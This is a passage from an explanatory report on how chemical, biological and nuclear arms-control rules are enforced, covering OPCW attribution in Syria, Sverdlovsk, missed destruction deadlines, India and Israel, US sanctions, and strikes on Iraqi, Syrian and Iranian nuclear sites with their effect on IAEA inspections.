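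| 17 November 2017 | Extended it for 30 days, in a Japanese draft | 12–2–1 |
| 10 April 2018 | Created a new team to attribute attacks | 12–2–1 |

China joined only the first of these vetoes and abstained on the rest.

Two days after the veto of 24 October, the team reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. The crater was consistent with a bomb dropped from the air, and impurities in the sarin matched the ingredients in Syria's former stockpile.

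Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town, had relied on samples that passed through opposition hands, and had taken no samples at the air base from which the aircraft supposedly flew. These were real weaknesses, but Syria had given the OPCW its own samples from the crater, and those also contained sarin. Russia also voted against extending the investigation before it could have read the findings. In November, it proposed continuing the investigation on condition that the team reopen the Khan Shaykhun case, and only four members supported the proposal.

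The mandate expired on 17 November 2017. Russia later closed the panel of experts on North Korea in the same way.

### The vote of June 2018

The OPCW faced this question twice in the spring of 2018. In March a Soviet-designed nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. In April a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. The United Kingdom and ten other governments asked for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all OPCW members.

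If the Conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, it decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting. On 27 June 2018 it voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and China voted against. The mandate covered attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed and the joint team had not already reported on. It had no expiry date, so Russia would need a majority to end it.

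Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the Conference had in effect amended the Convention without following the amendment procedure. Supporters replied that the Convention requires the Conference to take the measures needed to ensure compliance. The supporters have the better argument, because Article XII lets the Conference suspend a violator's rights and bring grave cases to the Security Council, and it can hardly do either without deciding who the violator is.

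The OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Latamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. In later reports, it blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib in 2018 and on Douma. The team also attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack to the Islamic State group, which makes it harder to argue that it only looked for evidence against the Syrian government. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* notes that Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that government forces had used chemical weapons.

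After the Latamenah report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites involved in the attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to clear up the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions; Russia, China and Iran voted against (Oman Observer). Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Executive Council and could no longer stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organisation (Asharq Al-Awsat). No member had received this penalty before (Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)).

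Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension of those rights "largely symbolic". Syria's government was fighting for survival and could manage without its vote at the OPCW. The OPCW could not freeze assets, arrest anyone or force its way into a Syrian base. Syria refused to deal with the new team and for two years blocked talks on its declaration by denying a visa to one of the OPCW's experts.

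But the findings were useful outside the OPCW. Western governments drew on them for their own sanctions, and the OPCW passes evidence to a UN body that prepares files for criminal prosecutions. In November 2023 French judges issued an arrest warrant for President Bashar al-Assad over the Ghouta attack. France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because Assad was head of state when the judges issued it, but said judges could issue a new one now that he had lost office.

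It is harder to say whether attribution deterred further attacks. The OPCW has not blamed Syria for any attack later than Douma, which happened before the vote. But by the time the team started work, the government had retaken most of the rebel areas near Damascus, and the United States, Britain and France had struck Syrian chemical weapons sites. Attribution, the government's gains or the strikes could explain the change.

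### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW had reported since 2014 that it could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. By May 2026 it had settled only 7 of the 26 problems it had identified. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in its chemical weapons program.

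In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites on the coast and in central Syria found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta (UN Press' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). The American delegate told the Security Council on 3 September that the bombs were M4000s, similar to the one dropped on Khan Shaykhun (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The bombs and rockets were empty. Syria has also declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

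These discoveries show that the Assad government hid part of its programme throughout the years Russia was urging the OPCW to close the file, though they do not by themselves prove who carried out any particular attack. In June Russia's delegate told supporters of the OPCW to "cool their ardour" and let others examine the finds properly. In September Russia said that the OPCW's staff could have settled the remaining questions long ago if they had acted in good faith. That claim is hard to reconcile with the discovery of weapons that Syria had never declared.

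Some evidence may be permanently lost. Inspectors visited sites near Aleppo in January 2026, and 75 undeclared cylinders have since disappeared from one of them. The Syrian army opened an investigation. The UK government complained in *This is a window of opportunity* (2025) that Israeli military action had delayed inspections, and Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that Israeli attacks had at times stopped the work completely.

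The OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Qatar and 66 other governments sponsored the decision, and the Executive Council adopted it by consensus (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*). The 2021 decision had required Syria first to complete all three tasks it had failed to carry out in 2020, but in November 2025 the members bypassed this requirement by letting the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". In late May 2026 the OPCW's Director-General reported that Syria had still completed none of the tasks.

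The change made sense because keeping the penalty would have punished a government that was opening the sites its predecessor had hidden. Still, the members relaxed the condition when they wanted to reward Syria's new leaders. China wants the issue "swiftly brought to a close".

In August 2026 inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW verification since 2014. A first missile was destroyed in November, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency.

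### The Soviet Union and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union, a great power itself rather than a client of one like Syria, broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a far larger scale and faced no international penalty.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. It has no inspectorate. States consult each other about problems under Article V, and a state that believes another has broken the rules can complain under Article VI to the Security Council, which may investigate. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people.

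In early April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and in March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation through the Biological Weapons Convention's consultation procedure. The Soviet government repeated its explanation and refused to discuss the matter further. The United States never brought a formal complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

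Some Western scientists believed the meat story for years. One of them, the American biologist Matthew Meselson, eventually helped to disprove it. He and his colleagues interviewed families in the city and mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip running from the military compound, and that sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979, and bad meat would not have caused illness in a straight line.

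By then Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had already acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and had banned the biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had defected to the United Kingdom in October 1989 and described the programme. The American and British governments raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, but kept the matter private because they were negotiating with him over nuclear arms and the future of Germany.

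In September 1992 Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological sites. Russia opened some former Biopreparat institutes but never its military laboratories, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. The American government still maintains that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme. Russia denies this, and no international body can check. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets.

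The lack of inspectors also makes it difficult to dismiss a bad accusation. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects on the island from an aircraft. The parties held their first formal meeting under Article V, and most of those that gave an opinion saw no link between the flight and the insects. But the British chairman could report only that the matter was too technically complex for a definite conclusion.

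Russia became the first state to use Article VI in October 2022, when it complained about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and proposed a Security Council investigation. Only Russia and China voted for it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments considered the accusation baseless, but any of the three states that voted against could have vetoed the investigation even if the accusation had been well founded.

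Inspectors would have made a difference at Sverdlovsk, though perhaps not to the penalty. After the Salisbury poisoning, the OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent within weeks. The organisation did not name a culprit, but the British government blamed Russia, and more than 20 countries joined it in expelling Russian diplomats. Russia, which denies responsibility, would have vetoed any response by the Security Council. It has no veto to protect its position in the OPCW. In November 2023 it failed to win re-election to the Executive Council for the first time, after Ukraine had accused it of using chemical agents on the battlefield.

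### Late by five years and by eleven

The United States and Russia both broke the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 2012, openly and with plenty of warning, by missing the final deadline to destroy their stockpiles. The treaty gave states ten years from 1997 and allowed one extension of up to five years, which both countries used in full. By the final date, the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its weapons and Russia about 62 per cent.

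Russia and the United States were both open about their chemical weapons. They had the two largest declared stockpiles in the world, some 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them, and OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction. Russia had started late because it lacked money, and other governments paid for part of its work. In the United States, people living near the depots opposed incinerators, and Congress ordered the army to find other methods for the sites in Kentucky and Colorado.

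The Convention doesn't allow a second extension. An amendment would have taken years and might have led other states to ask for more time. A formal finding of non-compliance could have led to the suspension of the two countries doing most of the world's chemical disarmament. In December 2011 the Conference instead decided, by 101 votes to 1, that states that missed the deadline were to finish "in the shortest time possible", set a planned completion date, report on their progress every year and receive visits from members of the Executive Council. The Conference did not call missing the deadline non-compliance or involve the Security Council.

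Iran cast the only vote against. It argued that the Conference was excusing a clear violation by the United States, and it wanted the violation recorded. Iran had a point legally, because a treaty deadline is binding whatever the reason for missing it.

Great-power status only partly explains this leniency. The arrangement also applied to Libya, which had stopped destroying its mustard gas during the 2011 civil war, and Albania faced no penalty for finishing more than two months after its 2007 deadline. The OPCW seems to tolerate openly acknowledged delays, whichever state is responsible. But Libya and Albania had small stockpiles and missed their deadlines by less. If Iran had owned a large stockpile, OPCW members would probably not have accepted an eleven-year delay on the same terms.

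The arrangement did achieve its purpose. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both under OPCW verification.

### India's exemption from the export rules

India never joined the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada considered it a breach of trust and ended nuclear cooperation with India.

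The test led the main exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common rules for nuclear trade. In 1992 the group decided that, outside the five nuclear-weapon states, its members should sell reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. This excluded India. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the Security Council condemned both and called on them to stop their weapons programmes, but imposed no sanctions.

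In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Indian Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to restore civilian nuclear trade. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia, largely to balance China. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and to place under IAEA safeguards 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building. It also agreed to sign an Additional Protocol and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

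The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked an exception for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest and wanted the trade to end automatically if India held another nuclear test. China also voiced doubts. After heavy American lobbying, including calls from President Bush and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, the group granted the waiver on 6 September 2008 without that condition.

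The group's guidelines are political commitments, not a treaty, so its members broke no law by changing them. Critics still saw a conflict with Article I of the NPT, because imported fuel for India's civilian reactors would leave more of its scarce domestic uranium for bombs. Supporters answered that the treaty allows exports to facilities under safeguards, and that inspectors would gain access to reactors previously closed to them.

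The waiver brought more Indian facilities under safeguards, but it left eight reactors and the whole weapons programme outside, and India still has not signed the treaty banning nuclear tests. The waiver also weakened the American case against exceptions for other countries. Pakistan asked for a similar deal, and the United States refused. In 2010 China went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, claiming that a contract signed before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. The United States disagreed but could do little about it.

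### Israel outside the treaty

Israel has not joined the NPT either. It has about 90 nuclear warheads by independent estimates, though it neither confirms nor denies having any. It belongs to the IAEA and accepts safeguards on a small research reactor at Soreq, but not on the reactor at Dimona that presumably produced its plutonium.

In the 1960s the United States tried to stop Israel from developing nuclear weapons. American scientists visited Dimona about once a year from 1961 to 1969, but Israel managed the tours so that they saw no sign of a weapons programme. In September 1969 President Richard Nixon and Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, reached a private understanding. Declassified American documents suggest that Israel agreed not to test or announce a weapon, and that the United States agreed to stop pressing it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

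The Security Council has called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards once, in Resolution 487, passed in 1981 after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq. The resolution called on Israel to do so "urgently" but contained no penalty. The United States voted for it, and Israel ignored it. In 2009, Arab states at the IAEA won a vote on a resolution expressing concern about Israel's nuclear capabilities, by 49 to 45 with 16 abstentions. They lost a similar vote the following year, 46 to 51, after American lobbying.

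### Who broke a rule, and who never accepted it?

| State | Had it accepted the rule? | Conduct | International response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria under Assad | Yes, in 2013 | Hidden weapons and repeated attacks | Suspension of OPCW voting rights |
| Soviet Union | Yes, in 1975 | Secret biological weapons programme | None beyond consultations |
| United States and Russia | Yes, in 1997 | Open delay in destroying chemical weapons | Yearly reports and visits |
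| India | No | Nuclear weapons outside the NPT | Condemnation in 1998, trade waiver in 2008 |
| Israel | No | Presumed nuclear weapons outside the NPT | Calls to accept safeguards |

The first three rows describe breaches. The last two concern states that lawfully kept a freedom most others gave up, and an inspectorate cannot find a state in non-compliance with an agreement it never signed. The NPT's exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states is also lawful. Critics who group all of these cases together as double standards leave out the distinction between breaches and lawful conduct.

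Lawful exemption is only part of the explanation. The Security Council can act against any threat to peace, whether or not the state concerned has signed a treaty. It has ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, but has never ordered India, Pakistan or Israel to do so. It treats North Korea differently partly because North Korea had joined the NPT and violated it, and partly because it has repeatedly threatened its neighbours. The rest of the difference is political, because the United States would veto sanctions on Israel, and all five permanent members have sold arms or nuclear technology to India or would like to.

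Governments usually defend leniency by arguing that a state threatened with punishment may leave the regime, as North Korea did. The chemical weapons deadlines are the best evidence for this view. The two great powers stayed in the Convention, accepted inspection for another decade and destroyed everything they had declared. They might have done so without leniency, because both had already spent billions on destruction and neither wanted the weapons. Still, it is hard to see what a harsher response would have added.

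The defence works less well for the Soviet Union. Quiet diplomacy may have helped Yeltsin to admit the programme, but the Soviet government had continued it for 17 years while a party to the Convention, and nobody ever verified that all of it had ended. India was never part of the regime, so the waiver could only bring it closer, and it partly did. Washington has been lenient towards Israel for more than half a century, and Dimona is still not under safeguards.

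Exemptions can also keep other states out of agreements. Egypt has refused to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention or an Additional Protocol as long as Israel remains outside the NPT. In 1995 the Arab states agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely only alongside a resolution, sponsored by Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, that called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2015 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document because the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on the zone.

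## What happens when states enforce the rules on their own?

A powerful state that cannot get a decision from the Security Council, or does not want one, can pressure an ally, impose its own sanctions or use force. A veto cannot stop any of these. Between 1975 and 1988, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan into giving up nuclear weapons programmes without the Council's involvement. But such enforcement depends on what one government is willing and able to do, and in Iran the use of force has ended most inspections.

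### Pressure on South Korea and Taiwan

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from the country. His government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. India's nuclear test in 1974 made American officials suspicious of such purchases. They warned Seoul that the plant would jeopardise American loans for its next power reactor and the whole security relationship. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and cancelled the French contract in January 1976.

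Taiwan started its nuclear programme in response to China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a Canadian research reactor, similar to the one that produced the plutonium for India's test, and built a small reprocessing laboratory. It relied on the United States for reactor fuel, arms and protection against China. In September 1976, under American pressure, it promised to give up reprocessing, but it secretly resumed work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Within weeks, Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

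The United States detected, judged and responded to the violations itself, mostly in private. It did not need a majority on the IAEA Board, and it spared two friendly governments a public finding against them.

This kind of pressure works only while the ally still expects protection. When President Jimmy Carter announced in 1977 that American ground troops would leave South Korea, he gave supporters of a South Korean bomb a new argument, though he shelved the plan two years later. The pressure also did not stop South Korean scientists from later carrying out the undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments that came before the IAEA Board in 2004.

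### Does the threat of sanctions deter?

The US Congress made the threat of sanctions routine in 1976 and 1977 by passing laws that cut off economic and military aid to countries that acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology outside safeguards. But American sanctions have stopped few weapons programmes since.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that the poor record of sanctions is misleading. Leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons programme. If they depend heavily on the United States and believe the threat, they never start, and no sanctions follow. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose from sanctions, so sanctions usually fail against them.

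Suppose that ten governments are tempted to build a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters eight of them. The other two go ahead, are sanctioned and continue anyway. Counting only the sanctions imposed would show two failures and no successes, even though the policy prevented eight of the ten programmes.

Miller tested the argument with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller measured a country's vulnerability by its economic and security dependence on the United States. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, the doctoral thesis behind Miller's article, reports that dependent states have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the late 1970s, and that this deterrent effect largely accounts for the fall in new programmes. According to Brown University's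 profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

South Korea and Taiwan had begun their nuclear weapons programmes before the threat of sanctions was clear. Miller argues in the thesis that sanctions can also stop a programme already under way, provided that the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment. Both conditions seem to have held for South Korea and Taiwan.

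Another possible explanation is that countries that depend on the United States for their security usually have American protection, and so have less need of a bomb. But South Korea and Taiwan had that protection in the early 1970s and tried to get a bomb anyway, which favours Miller's argument. The effect of the sanctions threat is harder to separate from the effects of other changes in the same period, such as the growth of the NPT's membership and the tighter export rules that followed India's test.

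Pakistan's case casts doubt on the claim, also made in Miller's thesis, that the United States stopped enforcing the rules selectively in the 1970s. Washington cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and in 1981 it waived the law behind the cutoff and offered $3.2 billion in aid. Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons. The threat that Miller describes therefore worked best when the United States wanted nothing more urgent from the country.

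Scholars have mostly accepted the central argument. In a roundtable on Miller's later book in the online forum ISSF, Julia MacDonald called the emphasis on American sanctions convincing and well supported. The roundtable also included doubts about whether Congress could keep up its role now that the two parties disagree so sharply about arms control. President Trump's withdrawal from the Iran deal had shown how easily one president can abandon another's commitments.

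### How American sanctions reach other countries

Cutting off aid does not hurt a country that receives none, and Iran has received none since its 1979 revolution. Ordinary "primary" sanctions forbid Americans to trade with Iran, but companies from other countries can take over that trade. Secondary sanctions are meant to prevent this by penalising foreign companies for business with Iran that has no connection with the United States.

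US secondary sanctions work mainly through banks. International companies often pay each other in dollars, and most of those payments pass through accounts that foreign banks hold with American ones. Under a 2010 law, the US Treasury can close these accounts to a foreign bank that handles significant transactions for listed Iranian customers, even if the bank's own government has no sanctions on Iran. The bank must choose between its Iranian business and its access to dollars, and for nearly every large bank, access to dollars is worth far more.

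At the end of 2011, Congress extended the threat to banks that processed oil payments through Iran's central bank. It exempted countries that kept significantly reducing their purchases, so buyers such as India, Japan and South Korea had a reason to cut back every six months. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, cites a World Bank finding that Iran's non-oil economy barely grew on average from 2012 to 2015.

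The effect on Iran's nuclear policy is less clear. Iran accepted limits in 2015, but it had installed thousands more centrifuges as sanctions tightened, and the United States had dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. This is what one would expect from Miller's argument for a government outside American influence with a programme already well under way.

Secondary sanctions have also changed how companies behave in countries whose governments opposed the policy. When the United States restored secondary sanctions on Iran in 2018, against the wishes of its European allies, the European Union forbade its companies to comply. Large companies such as the French oil company Total left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing their American business. European governments set up a payment channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they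 closed it.

China found a way round American sanctions on Iran. The US Treasury cut off the Bank of Kunlun in 2012 for its dealings with Iran, but the bank had little American business to lose and kept handling payments for Iranian oil. In the years before the 2026 war, China bought most of the oil that Iran exported, much of it through small private refineries that also had little American business to lose. Russia and China can therefore weaken American sanctions, though they cannot veto them.

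Sanctions can also disrupt trade that Washington does not mean to stop. NIAC cites Human Rights Watch's evidence that Iran had trouble importing medicine because banks feared penalties, even though the sanctions exempt humanitarian goods. And because the United States alone controls these sanctions, it can restore them whatever the inspectors report, as it did in 2018. NIAC argues that any future agreement must address Tehran's resulting doubt that compliance will bring lasting relief.

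### Osirak and Dair Alzour

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq belonged to the NPT and its nuclear material was under IAEA safeguards, but Israel was convinced that the reactor would produce plutonium for a bomb.

Twelve days later, all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council also noted the IAEA's testimony that Iraq had applied safeguards satisfactorily, and called the attack a serious threat to the entire safeguards system. The United States held back some fighter aircraft that Israel had ordered, but released them within about three months.

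Israel's bombing of a building at Dair Alzour, Syria, on the night of 5 to 6 September 2007 led to no resolution. American officials later described it as a nearly finished reactor of a North Korean type. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to destroy the building, but he refused and proposed taking the matter to the IAEA instead. He refused because American intelligence had found no plant for separating plutonium and had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel then attacked, and did not publicly admit it until 2018. Syria did not want to admit to having a reactor and did not retaliate.

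ElBaradei complained that governments with evidence of the reactor should have given it to the IAEA before the bombing, while inspectors could still check the building.

### The attacks on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, striking three sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow that Iran had built under a mountain. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

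During the bombing, Grossi warned in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the conflict could bring down the entire non-proliferation regime. Inspectors returned to Iran later that summer. According to the IAEA (2025), by November 2025 they had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones.

In February 2026 Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. Two days after the second round, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA once more stopped its work in Iran. It later reported damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant, severe damage to a heavy water plant, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station.

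A ceasefire began in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. The memorandum called on Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and said the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Iran soon ruled out visits to the bombed sites, Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports. But a day later Grossi said that inspections would go ahead and that the IAEA was working out the details, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Fighting resumed in early July, before inspectors had returned to any of the bombed sites.

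### What inspectors can still see

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location to the IAEA. The table shows the position in November 2026.

| Sites | Access for inspectors |
|---|---|
| Seven bombed plants that had held nuclear material, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan | None since the June 2025 attacks |
| Unfinished research reactor at Khondab, also bombed | Last visit on 14 May 2025 |
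| Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant | Never inspected; exact location unknown |
| Three units at the Bushehr power station | Visits in June and September 2026 |
| Ten other undamaged facilities and the smaller location | Visits to many of the undamaged facilities in 2025; none since February 2026 |

Bushehr is the only site inspected since the second war began. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) wrongly dates this from June 2025. Bushehr is also the least worrying facility on the list, because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent.

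The enrichment plant at Isfahan may matter most. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran non-compliant, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The IAEA does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material. Iran has said only that the attacks also hit it.

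The IAEA's last estimate, as of the day the first attacks began, was that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium. Most was enriched to 5 per cent or less, but 184 kilograms were at up to 20 per cent and 441 kilograms at up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the 60 per cent material. Grossi has estimated that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it after further enrichment.

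The IAEA can no longer say how much of this uranium exists, where it is or whether Iran is enriching more. In early 2026 commercial satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels and Iran refused. The agency knows even less about Iran's centrifuges, because it has had no access to the workshops that make them since February 2021.

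Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check such highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for 17 months. The gap also does lasting damage to "continuity of knowledge", the inspectors' term for the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets them trust an old measurement. Once they lose that record, they have to find and measure everything again.

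The bombing makes any shortfall harder to interpret. If inspectors return and find 400 kilograms instead of 441, Iran can say the rest is under the rubble, and this might be true. UNSCOM had a similar difficulty with the weapons Iraq destroyed in secret.

### Can a state refuse inspectors because it fears attack?

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, set out Iran's legal case in September 2026 in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He argued that Iran was unable to perform its obligations and had not suspended them. He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 lets a state suspend an obligation while the loss of something essential makes it impossible to carry out. Article 62 covers a radical and unforeseen change in the circumstances on which the parties had relied. Najafi also said that the IAEA had itself withdrawn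 its inspectors for safety reasons, and he blamed the attackers for the agency's loss of knowledge.

In November, Iran told the agency that it could not even discuss the return of inspectors while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites. According to AP, Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

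The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation", and Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. But the agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States take the same position and accuse Iran of "stonewalling".

Iran's argument is strongest for visits to bombed sites during the fighting and weaker for its other obligations. The IAEA wants a written report on the damaged facilities and their uranium, which Iran could prepare without admitting inspectors. For the plant at Isfahan, the agency offered to start by examining the design information in Tehran. Iran also kept inspectors out of its undamaged research facilities during the ceasefire, but admitted them to Bushehr, where attacks had damaged part of the site. International courts rarely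 accept either of the legal grounds Najafi cited. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected both when Hungary used them to justify abandoning a dam project on the Danube.

However, the main danger Iran describes is another attack, which the Western reply that nothing technical prevents access does not address. An accurate declaration would show where the surviving uranium is, and Iran has reason to worry that this information would reach the governments that bombed it. France, Germany and the United Kingdom took no part in the strikes, as they stressed in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026), so they cannot promise that the strikes will stop. The United States could make that promise, but it has kept the threat of force to pressure Iran.

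In its November report, the IAEA sought a compromise between these positions by proposing "technical and gradual measures" that would allow inspectors to return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran and the United States were negotiating again by then, according to Salem's (2026) *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. An assurance against attack would probably have to come from those talks, because the IAEA cannot provide one.

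### Do strikes delay the bomb or speed it up?

Iraq is the most closely studied case, and it supports both answers. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower, more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

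Critics of the strike add that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. Defenders reply that Saddam Hussein might otherwise have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Neither side can prove what Iraq would have done with the reactor. But inspectors had been visiting Osirak, and the programme that followed the bombing was much better hidden from them.

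The strike in Syria appears to have succeeded, since there is no public evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor. But Syria had relied on North Korean help for the first one and was in a civil war less than four years after the strike, so it would have struggled to start again in any case.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that limited strikes may halt a programme for a time, but that a country with advanced nuclear skills may respond by intensifying its efforts and moving them underground. Iran is far more advanced than Iraq was in 1981 or Syria was in 2007. It builds its own centrifuges, and bombing cannot destroy its engineers' knowledge.

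Attacks may also discourage other governments from accepting inspection. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers many targeted programmes that were under IAEA safeguards. Osirak and Iran's declared plants were under safeguards when they were attacked, but no state has bombed North Korea, which expelled its inspectors and built nuclear weapons.

In the summer of 2025, American estimates of how far the first attacks had set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to two years. The second war probably lengthened the delay, since it damaged more sites and killed many of the country's leaders, but it may also have strengthened the case in Tehran for building a bomb. The delay depends above all on whether Iran can still reach its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because a small plant could enrich it to weapons grade in a few weeks. Inspectors could have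 settled that question, but they last checked the material before the bombing began.

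## How do great powers influence the inspectorates themselves?

Inspectorates depend on powerful states, which pay most of their bills, help choose their directors, pass on intelligence about hidden sites and sit on their governing bodies. Pressure from these states has forced one director out of his job and helped to ruin one inspectorate. There is much less evidence that it has changed what inspectors reported.

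### Who pays for inspections?

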